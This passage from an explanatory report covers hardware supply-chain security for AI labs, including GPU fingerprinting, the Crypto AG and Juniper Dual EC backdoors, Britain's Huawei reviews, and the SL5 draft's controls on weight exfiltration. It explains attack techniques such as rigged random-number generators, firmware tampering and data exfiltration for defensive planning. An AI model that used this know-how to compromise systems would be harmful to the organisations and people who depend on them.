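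That perfect score came from two cards of different models, so it doesn't show that the method can tell apart two GPUs of the same model. Alpay and Alpay cite earlier research for that claim. An AI cluster may contain 100,000 copies of one accelerator, so a lab would need to test the method on many of them before relying on it.

The evidence is better for identifying a GPU's model. On a B200, the program sorted the processing units into two groups of 74, one for each half of the package, and measured 30 extra cycles for reads from one half to the other. An older V100 showed no such split. A seller who relabeled a V100 as a B200 would have trouble hiding the difference. One of these measurements takes about 2.5 seconds, so running it on 100,000 accelerators one after another would take less than three days.

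A dishonest cloud provider might still be able to cheat. The method stores digital fingerprints of the results, which reveal later changes to the data, but a provider that controls the server could presumably return an old recording from the right GPU. This risk is smaller for a lab that runs the test on its own clean server.

A matching fingerprint also doesn't prove that the hardware is free of tampering. Malicious firmware could leave the memory delays unchanged, and Alpay and Alpay say their method does not prove the firmware is sound. They consider vendor attestation stronger where it is available. A lab could use the timing test to check whether someone swapped a GPU during a repair. But if a foundry altered the chip before the lab's first measurement, that measurement would record the altered chip's fingerprint, and every later test would match it.

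## Network equipment: Crypto AG, Juniper and Huawei

Even a lab that designs its own accelerators has to connect them with equipment from other companies. During training, the accelerators constantly exchange data through network cards, switches and optical modules, and whoever controls that equipment may be able to read or corrupt that data. Governments have had this problem with communications suppliers for decades. Two intelligence agencies secretly owned the Swiss company Crypto AG, and an intruder altered the software of the American company Juniper. Britain spent years examining equipment from China's Huawei because it feared interference by the Chinese state.

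### Crypto AG

Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India and Argentina. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, signed a secret agreement in Munich and began running the company together, as DW recounts. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) draws on a classified CIA history of the operation. The agencies paid about $5.75 million for the company and hid their ownership with help from a Liechtenstein law firm. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, but the CIA stayed until 2018.

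Crypto AG's machines used a secret key to produce a long stream of digits, which they combined with the message. NSA specialists helped design weakened versions for most customers, while some friendly governments received secure ones. Suppose a machine has a very long key but its stream depends on only 40 secret bits. The digits can look random, but there are only about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible streams, and a computer that tries a billion a second can go through them all in 18 minutes.

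Customers did test the machines, but statistical tests only check whether the digits look random. According to Miller, the agencies wanted weaknesses that the usual tests would miss and that the company could explain as mistakes if anyone noticed. Comparing a machine with its design file wouldn't have helped either, because the weakness was in the design.

Some Crypto AG engineers came closer to the truth about the company's weakened machines. Peter Frutiger apparently fixed the weaknesses in Syria's machines without permission, and the company fired him in 1977 after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages. Mengia Caflisch, hired the following year, designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA feared it could not break it. The company built about 50 machines with her algorithm before managers stopped its use, and sold them to banks to keep them away from governments.

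The company also talked customers out of their doubts. Argentina grew suspicious of its machines after the Falklands War in 1982, so Crypto AG sent a mathematician to Buenos Aires. He blamed an old voice scrambler and assured officials that the main product was unbreakable, and Argentina kept buying. The company's location in Switzerland also reassured buyers, although a Swiss parliamentary inquiry later found that the country's intelligence service had known about the weakened machines since 1993.

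Buyers today can avoid secret algorithms by insisting on a published one such as AES, the standard cipher. Any two correct AES devices turn the same key and message into the same encrypted text, so a lab can compare one maker's device with another's. This test doesn't reveal whether a device generates its keys well, because a good device generates a different key every time. Juniper's customers were vulnerable because of how their devices generated keys.

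### Juniper

On December 17, 2015, Juniper announced that it had found unauthorized code in ScreenOS, the software that ran its NetScreen firewalls. One change added a master password, disguised as debugging text, that let anyone who knew it log in as an administrator. Another let an eavesdropper decrypt traffic on virtual private networks (VPNs), the encrypted connections that companies use to link their offices.

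The second change only replaced a few constants in the random-number generator. ScreenOS used Dual EC, a generator that the NSA had promoted and NIST had made a standard. It relies on two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical curve whose points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. If the generator's current secret number is *s*, it takes its output from the point *sQ* and its next secret from the point *sP*. Someone who chose the points so that *P* = *dQ*, and kept *d*, can calculate

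*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

and so get from the output to the next secret. After that, the attacker can predict every later random number, including the ones used to make encryption keys. The generator withholds 2 of the 32 bytes in each output, but this leaves only 65,536 possibilities to try. Nobody without *d* can practically calculate it from *P* and *Q*.

Juniper added Dual EC in 2008 with its own value of *Q*, and someone replaced that value in 2012. Juniper distributed the altered software as its official release, so neither a signature check nor attestation would have revealed the change. The firewalls kept working normally, and their random numbers still looked random.

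Juniper's reviewers missed the change for three years. When they found it, they put the old *Q* back but left Dual EC in place. Juniper had said that a second generator scrambled the output of Dual EC, which would have blocked the attack. Independent researchers compared the software versions and found that a programming error had kept the second generator from ever running. The release that introduced Dual EC had also lengthened a random value that the firewall sends unencrypted at the start of a VPN connection. The value went from 20 bytes to 32, which gave an eavesdropper enough raw output for the attack. In January 2016 Juniper promised to remove Dual EC. It has never explained publicly how it chose its original *Q*, so outsiders can't rule out that somebody knew the matching *d* from the start.

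In 2020 Juniper told members of Congress that an unnamed national government had made the 2012 change. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that people involved in the company's investigation blamed APT5, a hacking group linked to China. It also reported that Juniper had adopted Dual EC because the Pentagon wanted it. The reporter, Jordan Robertson, had also co-written the disputed Supermicro stories. In this case the altered code is public and only the culprit is in doubt. If Bloomberg is right, the generator that the US government pushed Juniper to adopt gave a foreign government an easy way in.

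### How Britain examined Huawei's equipment

British telephone companies began buying from Huawei in the 2000s. In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the government. Huawei owned and funded the center and gave it source code and equipment. British intelligence officials led the appointment of its senior managers and could decide which products the center examined.

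The center had 38 staff at the end of 2018. They needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers, and recruits worked under escort until they had it. Over two years, four recruits started work and then failed the vetting. Specialists examined individual products and built copies of operators' networks to study how the products worked together. They completed 27 product evaluations in 2017 and 39 in 2018, and aimed to examine every relevant product at least every two years.

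An oversight board began supervising the center in 2014. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired it, a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from the government and telephone companies. The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked each year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering and reported no major concerns.

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* gave only "limited assurance" that Britain had dealt with the risks to national security. Huawei had been sending the center only part of its source code. By December 2017 it had resent every package, and each contained more code than before. Some security-critical third-party software would also lose long-term support in 2020, before the products that used it reached the end of their planned lives.

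The following year's findings were harsher. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, the center had reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to operators in 2018, and Huawei had made no material progress on the earlier complaints. One version of its software for 4G base stations contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions. A later version had only six copies but still contained code that appeared vulnerable to ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006. Huawei's programmers had also written instructions that replaced safe memory functions with unsafe ones of a kind that its own rules prohibited, so a reviewer reading the main code would see the safe function's name while the equipment ran the unsafe one.

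The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused these defects, but an intelligence agency doesn't need to plant a flaw in a product if it can exploit one of the hundreds already there.

### Matching the source code to the running software

The center's specialists read source code, but equipment runs a binary, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from that code. If Huawei had compiled different source code for its customers, the center would have reviewed software that those customers were not running. The center therefore tried to compile the source code itself and compare the result with the official release that Huawei had built in China, a test the board called binary equivalence.

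The test works only if the same source code reliably produces the same binary, and at Huawei it often did not. Some of the company's compilers could produce different results from identical code, and some changed their output according to settings on the engineer's machine. The computers that built the software contained leftovers from earlier projects, and components with the same version number differed. The center therefore had no practical way to tell innocent mismatches from malicious ones.

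By early 2018, months of joint work had produced one product that the center could rebuild reliably. British operators could not install that version because it depended on other software versions that their networks did not have. In 2020, Huawei supplied eight builds that the center could link to source code, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). Huawei promised to do the same for all official releases of the network products it sold in Britain. But the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software that year.

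A successful match would not have shown that the code was safe, as the board pointed out in 2019. A compiler with a hidden backdoor could insert the same malicious instructions into both builds, and the binaries would still match. Operators also have to confirm that their equipment is running that release, and the comparison does not cover the chips.

Britain had a cooperative vendor, years of access and dozens of cleared specialists, and it still struggled to make this connection. An AI lab has far less power over its suppliers, but it could ask whether the firms that review firmware under the Open Compute Project's SAFE program build the binary themselves, since the vendor's fingerprint may belong to code other than what they reviewed. For many Ethernet switches, a lab can also use SONiC, an open-source operating system, and compile it on its own computers, though the software that controls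 the switch chip is usually closed.

### Huawei's response and the removal order

The 2019 report said only that the NCSC did not attribute the defects it had found to the Chinese state, but Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, said the report confirmed that the company's equipment had no backdoors (Huawei (2019)). Huawei accepted the criticism of its engineering and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving it, but the board complained that there was no detailed plan for the spending.

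In January 2020 Britain planned to let Huawei supply part of its 5G networks. The government reversed this decision in July, after the United States restricted the company's access to chips made with American technology. Telecoms Tech News (2020) reported that operators had to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of the year and remove what they had by 2027, and that the responsible minister expected this to delay 5G by a year. A Huawei spokesman called the decision disappointing and warned of higher bills.

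The legal order, the UK government's *Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003*, followed in October 2022. In it, ministers argued that Chinese law could force Huawei or its employees to help the state, and that American sanctions had pushed the company toward "unknown and untested" components. They also cited Huawei's poor engineering and Britain's growing dependence on the company. They did not say that anyone had found a backdoor. The order required operators to remove Huawei from the most sensitive functions of their networks by the end of 2023, from certain high-speed links by the end of 2025, and from all of 5G by the end of 2027. Home fiber networks may keep Huawei equipment for up to 35 percent of premises.

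In March 2025 a minister told Parliament that the UK was on course for the 2027 deadline, according to Parallel Parliament's *Draft Electronic Communications (Networks and Services) (Designated Vendor Directions) (Penalties) Order 2025* (2025). Outsiders would find this hard to check. When asked for a list of companies that had broken the order, the communications regulator, Ofcom, replied that it held no such list, according to its *Freedom of Information request* (2026). The order went to 35 companies, and Ofcom collects progress reports on it and passes them to the minister. The government has meanwhile closed the Huawei oversight board and says stronger arrangements within the responsible department have replaced it, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

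Britain may soon apply similar rules to data centers. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, August 2026) describes proposals that would let ministers order a data-center company to stop using a supplier or remove the supplier's equipment. The public notice would not have to name the supplier, and ministers could forbid the company from discussing the order. A lab renting space from the company might therefore never learn that the government distrusted equipment carrying its data.

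### Switches, network cards and optical modules

A cluster's network carries a lot of valuable data. Each accelerator in a Vera Rubin rack can have 1.6 terabits per second of network capacity outside the rack. At that speed, a model with a trillion 8-bit weights crosses the link in 5 seconds.

| Equipment | Main suppliers | When it handles unencrypted data |
|---|---|---|
| Switches inside a rack | NVIDIA | When the accelerators don't encrypt their traffic, or when the switch does arithmetic on it |
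| Network cards | NVIDIA, Broadcom, AMD | When the card does the encrypting, or nobody does |
| Switches between racks | NVIDIA, Arista, Cisco and others, many using Broadcom chips | When the servers don't encrypt their traffic, or encryption covers only one cable at a time |
| Optical modules | InnoLight and Eoptolink of China, Coherent of the United States | When the card or switch sends unencrypted data |

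Network cards are the most dangerous of these because they have the direct access to a server's memory that Eclypsium used in its experiment. Switches carry traffic from many machines, and an intruder might be able to send data out through their management computers. Optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light and back, carry everything on one fiber but have little room to store it, so a spy would probably need a second compromised device to collect what a module copied. Sabotage is easier, since a module only has to corrupt the signal or switch itself off.

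Chinese companies make a large share of these modules, and a lab would struggle to inspect them all. If 100,000 accelerators each have one 1.6-terabit link and the network has three levels of switches at full capacity, it needs up to

100,000 × 3 × 2 = 600,000

modules, one at each end of every link. Britain's order exempted purely passive equipment, which takes no part in processing data. An optical fiber fits that description, but a typical high-speed module contains a signal processor and firmware.

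Encrypting the traffic covers far more of this equipment than inspection can. If the sending accelerator encrypts the data and only the receiving accelerator can decrypt it, the cards, switches and modules between them carry only encrypted data. Authenticated encryption, which adds a short code to each message, also lets the receiver detect changes. An attacker who intercepts and alters a router during shipping then gains less, because the router can't decrypt the data it carries.

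Many networks use link encryption, a weaker method that protects each cable separately. Every switch decrypts the data and encrypts it again for the next cable, so an altered switch can read all of it. Encryption in the network card is better, but the lab then has to trust the card. Google published a protocol called PSP for doing this at high speed. Full encryption between accelerators also conflicts with a feature of some NVIDIA switches, which reduce traffic by adding up results from several accelerators, because a switch can't add numbers that are encrypted in the ordinary way.

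Encryption can't stop a switch from dropping traffic. The switch can also record which machines communicate, when and how much, which may reveal that a training run has started or failed. Encryption doesn't protect data inside the accelerators, and it doesn't protect traffic if the keys came from a random number generator like Juniper's. A lab can reduce the risk of a bad generator by mixing random numbers from two unrelated sources, since the result stays unpredictable if either source is good.

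### The Rule of Two

The NSA applies the same idea to encryption. Its Commercial Solutions for Classified program protects classified government data with commercial products, and NSA policy requires officials to consider the program first when they need such protection. A common design puts two encryption devices in series. The inner device encrypts the data, the outer device encrypts the result with a different key, and a matching pair at the other end removes the layers in reverse order. NSA's *Commercial Solutions for Classified*, a set of briefing slides, states that the inner and outer components must be diverse. People often call this the Rule of Two.

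*What is Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC)?*, a page by Curtiss-Wright, which sells such products, explains that the second layer of encryption protects data if the first fails, whether through mistakes in setup and use or a deliberate attack. If a Juniper firewall had been the outer device in 2013 and another company's product the inner one, an eavesdropper who knew *d* could have removed Juniper's layer but would have found more encrypted data underneath.

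The benefit depends on the two devices failing independently. Suppose a state has a 1 in 100 chance of being able to break each device. If the chances are independent, it can break both with a probability of

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. But if there is a 1 in 200 chance that one hidden flaw affects both devices, the overall risk is at least 1 in 200, which is 50 times higher.

Devices from different brands may not be independent, because they may contain the same processor, random-number chip or software library. In 2014, Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the OpenSSL library, affected products from many companies. Dual EC was also the default random-number generator in a library that the security company RSA sold to other manufacturers. According to Curtiss-Wright's *Leveraging Secure Commercial Routing Technology to Protect Data-in-motion*, the NSA originally required two separate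 vendors but now allows some designs in which one manufacturer supplies both layers, if it shows that the two products are sufficiently independent. This is reasonable protection against programming errors, but a government that controls the manufacturer can compromise both layers.

One state can also compromise two competing suppliers. In 2020 Swiss public television reported that Omnisec, a Swiss rival of Crypto AG, had sold weakened encryption devices as well. A customer who distrusted Crypto AG and added an Omnisec device might have gained no protection.

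The rule is also weak where the layers end. NSA's *CSfC Customer Handbook* describes a version for mobile devices in which both layers end on the user's device, so an attacker who controls that device can read the data after decryption. Using two devices in series also makes sabotage easier, because disabling either one cuts the connection.

For a lab, the rule works best on the few links that leave the building. Inside the cluster, giving each of 100,000 accelerators two layers of 800-gigabit encryption devices would take 400,000 devices. Encrypting once in the accelerator and again in the network card would be more practical, but both layers would share a supplier if NVIDIA made both parts. A Broadcom card would give the second layer a different vendor, though both companies would still depend on TSMC to make their chips.

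## The draft Security Level 5 standard and what a lab could do now

The draft standard for Security Level 5 (SL5) specifies only a few hardware precautions exactly, one of which is using encryption devices from two different companies. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group founded in March 2025, published the draft a year later. The group wants AI labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of choosing to. Much of the draft's advice on buying hardware is general, and some of it depends on chipmakers or the US government, so a lab ordering a cluster today has to work out most of the details itself.

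### RAND's advice on buying hardware

The draft takes its security levels from RAND's 2024 report, which recommends closer scrutiny of hardware at each successive level. At Level 3, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, RAND advises buying every device from a supplier that has been reviewed and found reasonably secure, and avoiding companies accused of espionage. A lab that buys from well-known brands probably does this already. Level 4 requires an audit confirming that the source code in all the hardware is secure. RAND described GPUs and network cards as "a particularly large gap" in this respect, and a lab still can't audit NVIDIA's hardware itself because the firmware is closed.

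At SL5, a lab must either develop its own hardware or buy only what reliable, well-informed experts continuously vet and recommend. RAND suggests that the national security community could provide a short list of trusted suppliers. It also calls for formal proofs that the most critical components are correct, and frequent inspections of every device for drill holes, planted bugs and replaced cables.

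RAND gives weekly inspections as an example. At five minutes per compute tray, inspecting a cluster of 100,000 Vera Rubin accelerators every week would take 52 full-time inspectors. RAND wants nobody to handle the equipment alone, and working in pairs would raise the number to 104.

RAND's experts disagreed about how much of this was necessary. Some thought the Level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded that nobody could reach SL5 yet, and that anyone trying would probably need help from the national security community to do so.

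### What the draft specifies and what it leaves to NIST

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as notes on NIST's catalog of security controls. The notes on AI accelerators are fairly specific. For most of the supply chain, the instruction is to apply another NIST document, SP 800-161, a general guide to supply-chain risk.

| Subject | Instruction in the draft | What the lab must still decide |
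|---|---|---|
| Accelerator security features | Put them in the purchase contract before the chip's design is final | What to do if the vendor refuses |
| Acceptance tests | Test three security features on a sample | How many accelerators to test |
| Tamper protection | Protect the computing cores and memory as well as the root of trust | Which methods to use |
| Encryption between sites | Use two devices in series from different suppliers | Whether the two devices share parts |
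| Physical inspection | Follow NIST, using methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests | How many parts to inspect and what to compare them with |
| Supplier diversity | Follow NIST, "where feasible" | Which parts need a second source |
| Subcontractors | Follow NIST in passing security duties down the supply chain | Which duties to pass on and how to check them |
| Counterfeits | Follow NIST in using lists of approved sellers and manufacturers | Whom to put on the lists |

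The general advice is sound but hard to follow for an AI cluster. TSMC makes the processors for all the leading accelerators, so a lab can't diversify that part of its supply chain. A security duty in a lab's contract with NVIDIA binds a board plant only if NVIDIA puts the same duty in its contract with that plant, and it binds the makers of small components only if the plant does the same with them. Such clauses won't deter a spy on the assembly line, and are useful mainly because they can give the lab a right to inspect.

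### Features to order before the design is final

A lab that wants a new security feature in a chip has to ask for it well before tapeout, when engineers send the finished design to the foundry. Thiergart and colleagues list the features to demand, including a root of trust, attestation, encrypted links between accelerators and protection against tampering.

They also want each accelerator to control access to its own memory, so that even a compromised server can't read the weights. NVIDIA's Blackwell doesn't meet this goal because it relies on the server's processor for part of this protection, and the TEE.fail researchers showed how someone with physical access can defeat that processor's security. A research design called Ascend-CC leaves the server's processor out of the trusted part of the system. It is designed for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, so an American lab would need another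 chipmaker to adopt the idea.

Signed code can still leak data. An attacker who controls the server might copy out the weights by running approved operations in an unplanned order, even if each operation is harmless alone. The accelerator could reject any sequence that the lab hasn't approved. Alternatively, the lab could combine many small operations into a few large programs and check each one as a whole. This needs no help from the chipmaker but makes the software harder to write.

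The draft standard would have accelerators accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer. This seems too weak, because it gives no protection against a state that can use the manufacturer's key. A lab should ask for accelerators that also check for the lab's own signature, as in Caliptra.

### What the acceptance tests would miss

Before accepting a delivery, the lab should test a sample of accelerators to confirm that the server can't read protected memory, that attestation produces valid signatures, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Vendors make mistakes, and a security feature may be switched off or broken.

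These three tests only check whether the advertised features work, and don't search for hidden ones. An accelerator with a trojan that switches off memory protection would pass all three unless the tester happened to send the trojan's trigger.

Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who alters a chip during manufacturing can bypass every other protection. They want chipmakers to use anti-tamper technology throughout design, manufacturing and assembly, but they don't explain how a buyer would confirm that the technology had worked.

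The draft standard also acknowledges that private companies can't use the Trusted Foundry program unless they are contracting for the government, though it suggests the program could help with some components if officials cooperate. It lists as an open question whether accelerators with the required features will be available in time. The appendix has a separate list of two open questions about supply-chain security, both about harmful data. The omission of hardware from that list is strange, since the first draft is supposed to cover the work that takes longest.

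### Limiting what can leave

In *Security*, a 2025 conference talk, Thiergart said there was no time to move the supply chain to the United States, so labs would need other protections to compensate. The most useful of these are designed on the assumption that some of the hardware is already compromised.

Under the draft, the machines that hold the weights sit in a closed network called a Weight Enclave. Hardware at its edge limits how fast data can leave, whatever the computers inside try to do. If a model takes up 1 terabyte and the limit is 10 kilobytes a second, copying it out takes

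1,000,000,000,000 / 10,000 = 100,000,000 seconds,

or about three years, even if the thief uses the entire connection and nobody notices. By then the model would probably be out of date.

The real margin is smaller because, as RAND points out, a thief could take just 4 bits of each weight and still have a decent model, and part of a model may also be dangerous. RAND recommends assuming that the useful portion is at most a tenth of the full size. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes, which would take less than four months to steal at 10 kilobytes a second. RAND's example of a limit for Level 4 is stricter, at 5 percent of the model's size per year, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second for the same model.

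Ten kilobytes is roughly 1,700 English words, so the connection could supply about 400 people with text as fast as they could read it. This is enough for a lab's own researchers if they are careful, but far too little for a public chatbot. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing a model's reasoning from its answers and by moving work that needs a lot of data inside the enclave. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

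The limiter has a supply chain too, and a trojan in it could remove the bandwidth limit. But the device can be very simple. RAND suggests using cables with limited bandwidth, and a lab could put two limiters from different makers in series. A limiter also doesn't need an advanced chip, so it is one component that an accredited military foundry could make.

Instead of using the cable, a tampered server might send data out by radio, as the bugs in the Moscow typewriters did. Thiergart and colleagues require shielded racks that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion, across a wide range of frequencies. An implant could also store the weights until a technician discards the board or sends it away for repair, since a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte. The lab should therefore destroy failed boards from the enclave on site.

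Bandwidth limits don't protect small secrets. At 10 kilobytes a second, a 32-byte encryption key would take about 3 milliseconds to leave. Thiergart notes that a valuable research idea may be only a few lines of code. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), found that such ideas can also leak through conversations and visible screens, which no limiter covers. Bandwidth limits don't prevent sabotage either, because an implant that corrupts a training run or shuts down the servers doesn't have to send anything out.

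### Two suppliers and repeated calculations

The draft requires different suppliers only for the devices that encrypt traffic between sites. Buying two brands of accelerator is less clearly beneficial, because it protects against a complete shutdown but gives a thief two chances to steal any model stored on both. A lab worried mainly about theft should keep its most valuable model on one brand and use the other for different work.

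Two brands can also check each other's results. The lab repeats part of a calculation on the second brand and investigates any difference. Checking 1 percent of the steps in a training run would catch a trojan that corrupts 500 of them with a probability of

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99 percent,

but would miss one that corrupts a single step 99 times out of 100. The second brand also has to hold the weights while it does the check, which gives a thief another place to steal them.

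Untampered chips also sometimes give different results, because computers round numbers and the order of a calculation can affect the answer. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. The lab therefore has to tolerate small differences, and a careful saboteur could try to stay within that tolerance.

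For multiplying large grids of numbers, or matrices, which is most of an accelerator's work, there is a much cheaper check than repeating everything. The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds described it in the 1970s. If an accelerator reports that *A* times *B* equals *C*, the checker picks a random column of zeros and ones, *r*, and tests whether

*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*.

With exact arithmetic, a wrong *C* passes a single test at most half the time, so it passes 20 independent tests less than once in a million. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes about a trillion steps, and 20 tests take about 6 billion, or 0.6 percent as many. A small trusted processor could therefore check a much faster untrusted one. The tests must again allow for rounding errors, and they don't cover the accelerator's other operations. They also can't detect theft, because an accelerator that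 copies the weights can still give correct answers.

### A purchasing plan for one cluster

The table sets out a plan for 100,000 Vera Rubin accelerators, using the same assumptions about inspection times and prices as the earlier estimates.

| Step | Who has to agree | Cost or delay |
|---|---|---|
| Attest every accelerator and refuse outdated firmware | The lab alone | About 12,500 requests |
| Read the management firmware in every tray | The lab alone | 2,100 hours, or five weeks for ten technicians |
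| Destroy failed parts from the enclave | The lab alone, if it owns the machines | Perhaps $27 million a year |
| X-ray the boards before the plant attaches cold plates | Board maker and NVIDIA | Ten machines for five weeks |
| Seal the trays and issue a signed parts list for each | Tray maker | About 460 hours to check the seals |
| Photograph the circuits of a sample accelerator | NVIDIA, TSMC and the memory makers | Over $100 million for microscopes, and at least a month |
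| Add new security features to the chip | NVIDIA | Years |
| Get a vetted list of suppliers, or chips from accredited foundries | US government | No published schedule |

The estimate for failed parts assumes that one in ten accelerator faults requires a replacement and that each replacement costs $30,000. The lab would also lose any refund that depends on returning the failed part.

A lab can start on the first three steps with a cluster it already owns. It should also buy spares with the original order, keep new machines off its main network until they pass, and put a bandwidth limiter around the machines that hold its most valuable weights. These steps should catch altered firmware and crude substitutions, and they would make stealing a whole model much slower. They would do little against a trojan in the silicon.

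The lab needs to negotiate the vendor's part before it signs the order, while it still has leverage. X-raying the boards before the cold plates go on is probably the best thing to ask for, because it covers every board and costs little compared with a cluster worth billions. For microscopy, it makes more sense for several labs to pay one independent laboratory to inspect a few accelerators from each generation. NVIDIA would then have to trust only that laboratory with its reduced layout files.

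New chip features will take longest. Thiergart and colleagues say only that they need years of development. If NVIDIA agreed to a feature in December 2026, it could easily come too late for the accelerators that labs install in 2028. The draft leaves open whether such features will be available, and this timing suggests they may not be.

The Task Force's plan to let labs switch to SL5 within six months also has a hardware weakness. A lab can write new access rules or move its staff in six months, but it can't photograph boards as they left the factory two years earlier. It could have to replace the cluster or accept machines with no recorded history. Serial numbers, seals and photographs are cheap to collect at delivery, and a lab should collect them for any cluster that might one day hold a model it wants to protect at SL5.

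### What a government could add

A government could provide some help at little expense. Intelligence agencies may already know which suppliers a hostile state has penetrated and could tell labs, which have no way to find out themselves. Government contractors can also get encryption devices that the NSA certifies to a higher standard than the draft requires. A lab with a defense contract might be able to use an accredited foundry for that work, but it probably couldn't order parts for a commercial training cluster from one.

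Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes a much larger program over two to three years. The Commerce Department would trace AI hardware from the factory to the data center, including shipping routes, and identify parts that come from a single source or a hostile country. Officials could then draw up lists of trusted suppliers, fund American production of the most critical parts and stockpile them. Other agencies would release some of the government's anti-tamper technology, which is partly secret, and run test sites where specialists try to break into AI hardware.

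The government would also build secure data centers, starting with small ones that run finished models. Full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and companies would help operate them, as they do at the Energy Department's national laboratories.

The tracing and the supplier lists would fill the largest gaps in the draft. A reserve would be more useful for power supplies and management modules than for accelerators, which become outdated within a few years. The new data centers would have better guards and thicker walls, but their accelerators would presumably come from the same factories as everyone else's. The small sites look more promising for hardware integrity because inspectors could examine everything. A site with 1,000 accelerators needs only 500 boards, which one X-ray machine could inspect in about 83 hours.

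No one in the federal government is clearly responsible for such a program. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) points out that data centers are not on the government's list of critical infrastructure, so no federal agency has the job of studying new threats to them or leading the response to an attack. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the government should stop treating the labs' security as a private business decision. Work on standards has begun. NIST (2026) held a workshop with talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for Level 3, and a framework from the government's AI standards center.

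### Whether labs would accept the burden

The labs are far from Level 5. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a December 2026 Financial Times report that both companies are at or just below Level 3. At that level, RAND's hardware advice is little more than to choose reputable suppliers.

There are good reasons to doubt that labs will reach SL5 voluntarily. A lab that isolates its network and waits for inspections will work more slowly than a rival that does neither. Nevo makes the same point, and adds that a company bears only a fraction of the harm if a foreign state steals or sabotages its models. The measures in RAND's report that reduce productivity the most were also the most controversial among its experts. A lab under pressure might adopt a weaker version and call it SL5, particularly since the draft lets a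 company's own security chief certify its buildings.

The draft's acknowledgments include senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, though this doesn't mean that they or their employers endorse all of it. According to a MATS profile, the Task Force is also building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with leading labs. This shows interest among security teams, but those teams don't decide how much a company will slow down. The Task Force itself expects SL5 to come too late by default. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that without a change of course, AI will be automating its own research before any lab reaches SL5.

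Thiergart suggests rewarding labs that reach Level 4 or 5 with cheaper power or exemptions from building rules. Power and construction limit how fast labs can grow, so these rewards might partly make up for the speed labs lose by adding security. A legal requirement on every leading American lab would keep any of them from getting ahead of the others by ignoring security, though foreign competitors would still have that advantage.

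The hardware measures should meet less resistance than the isolated network because researchers would hardly notice X-rayed servers or a second signature on the firmware. The costs fall mainly on the purchasing department and suppliers, and NVIDIA could spread the cost of a new chip feature over all its customers. A government that doubted labs would accept the full standard could still start with the supplier lists, the test sites and pressure on chipmakers, since these would help even the labs that refused the rest.
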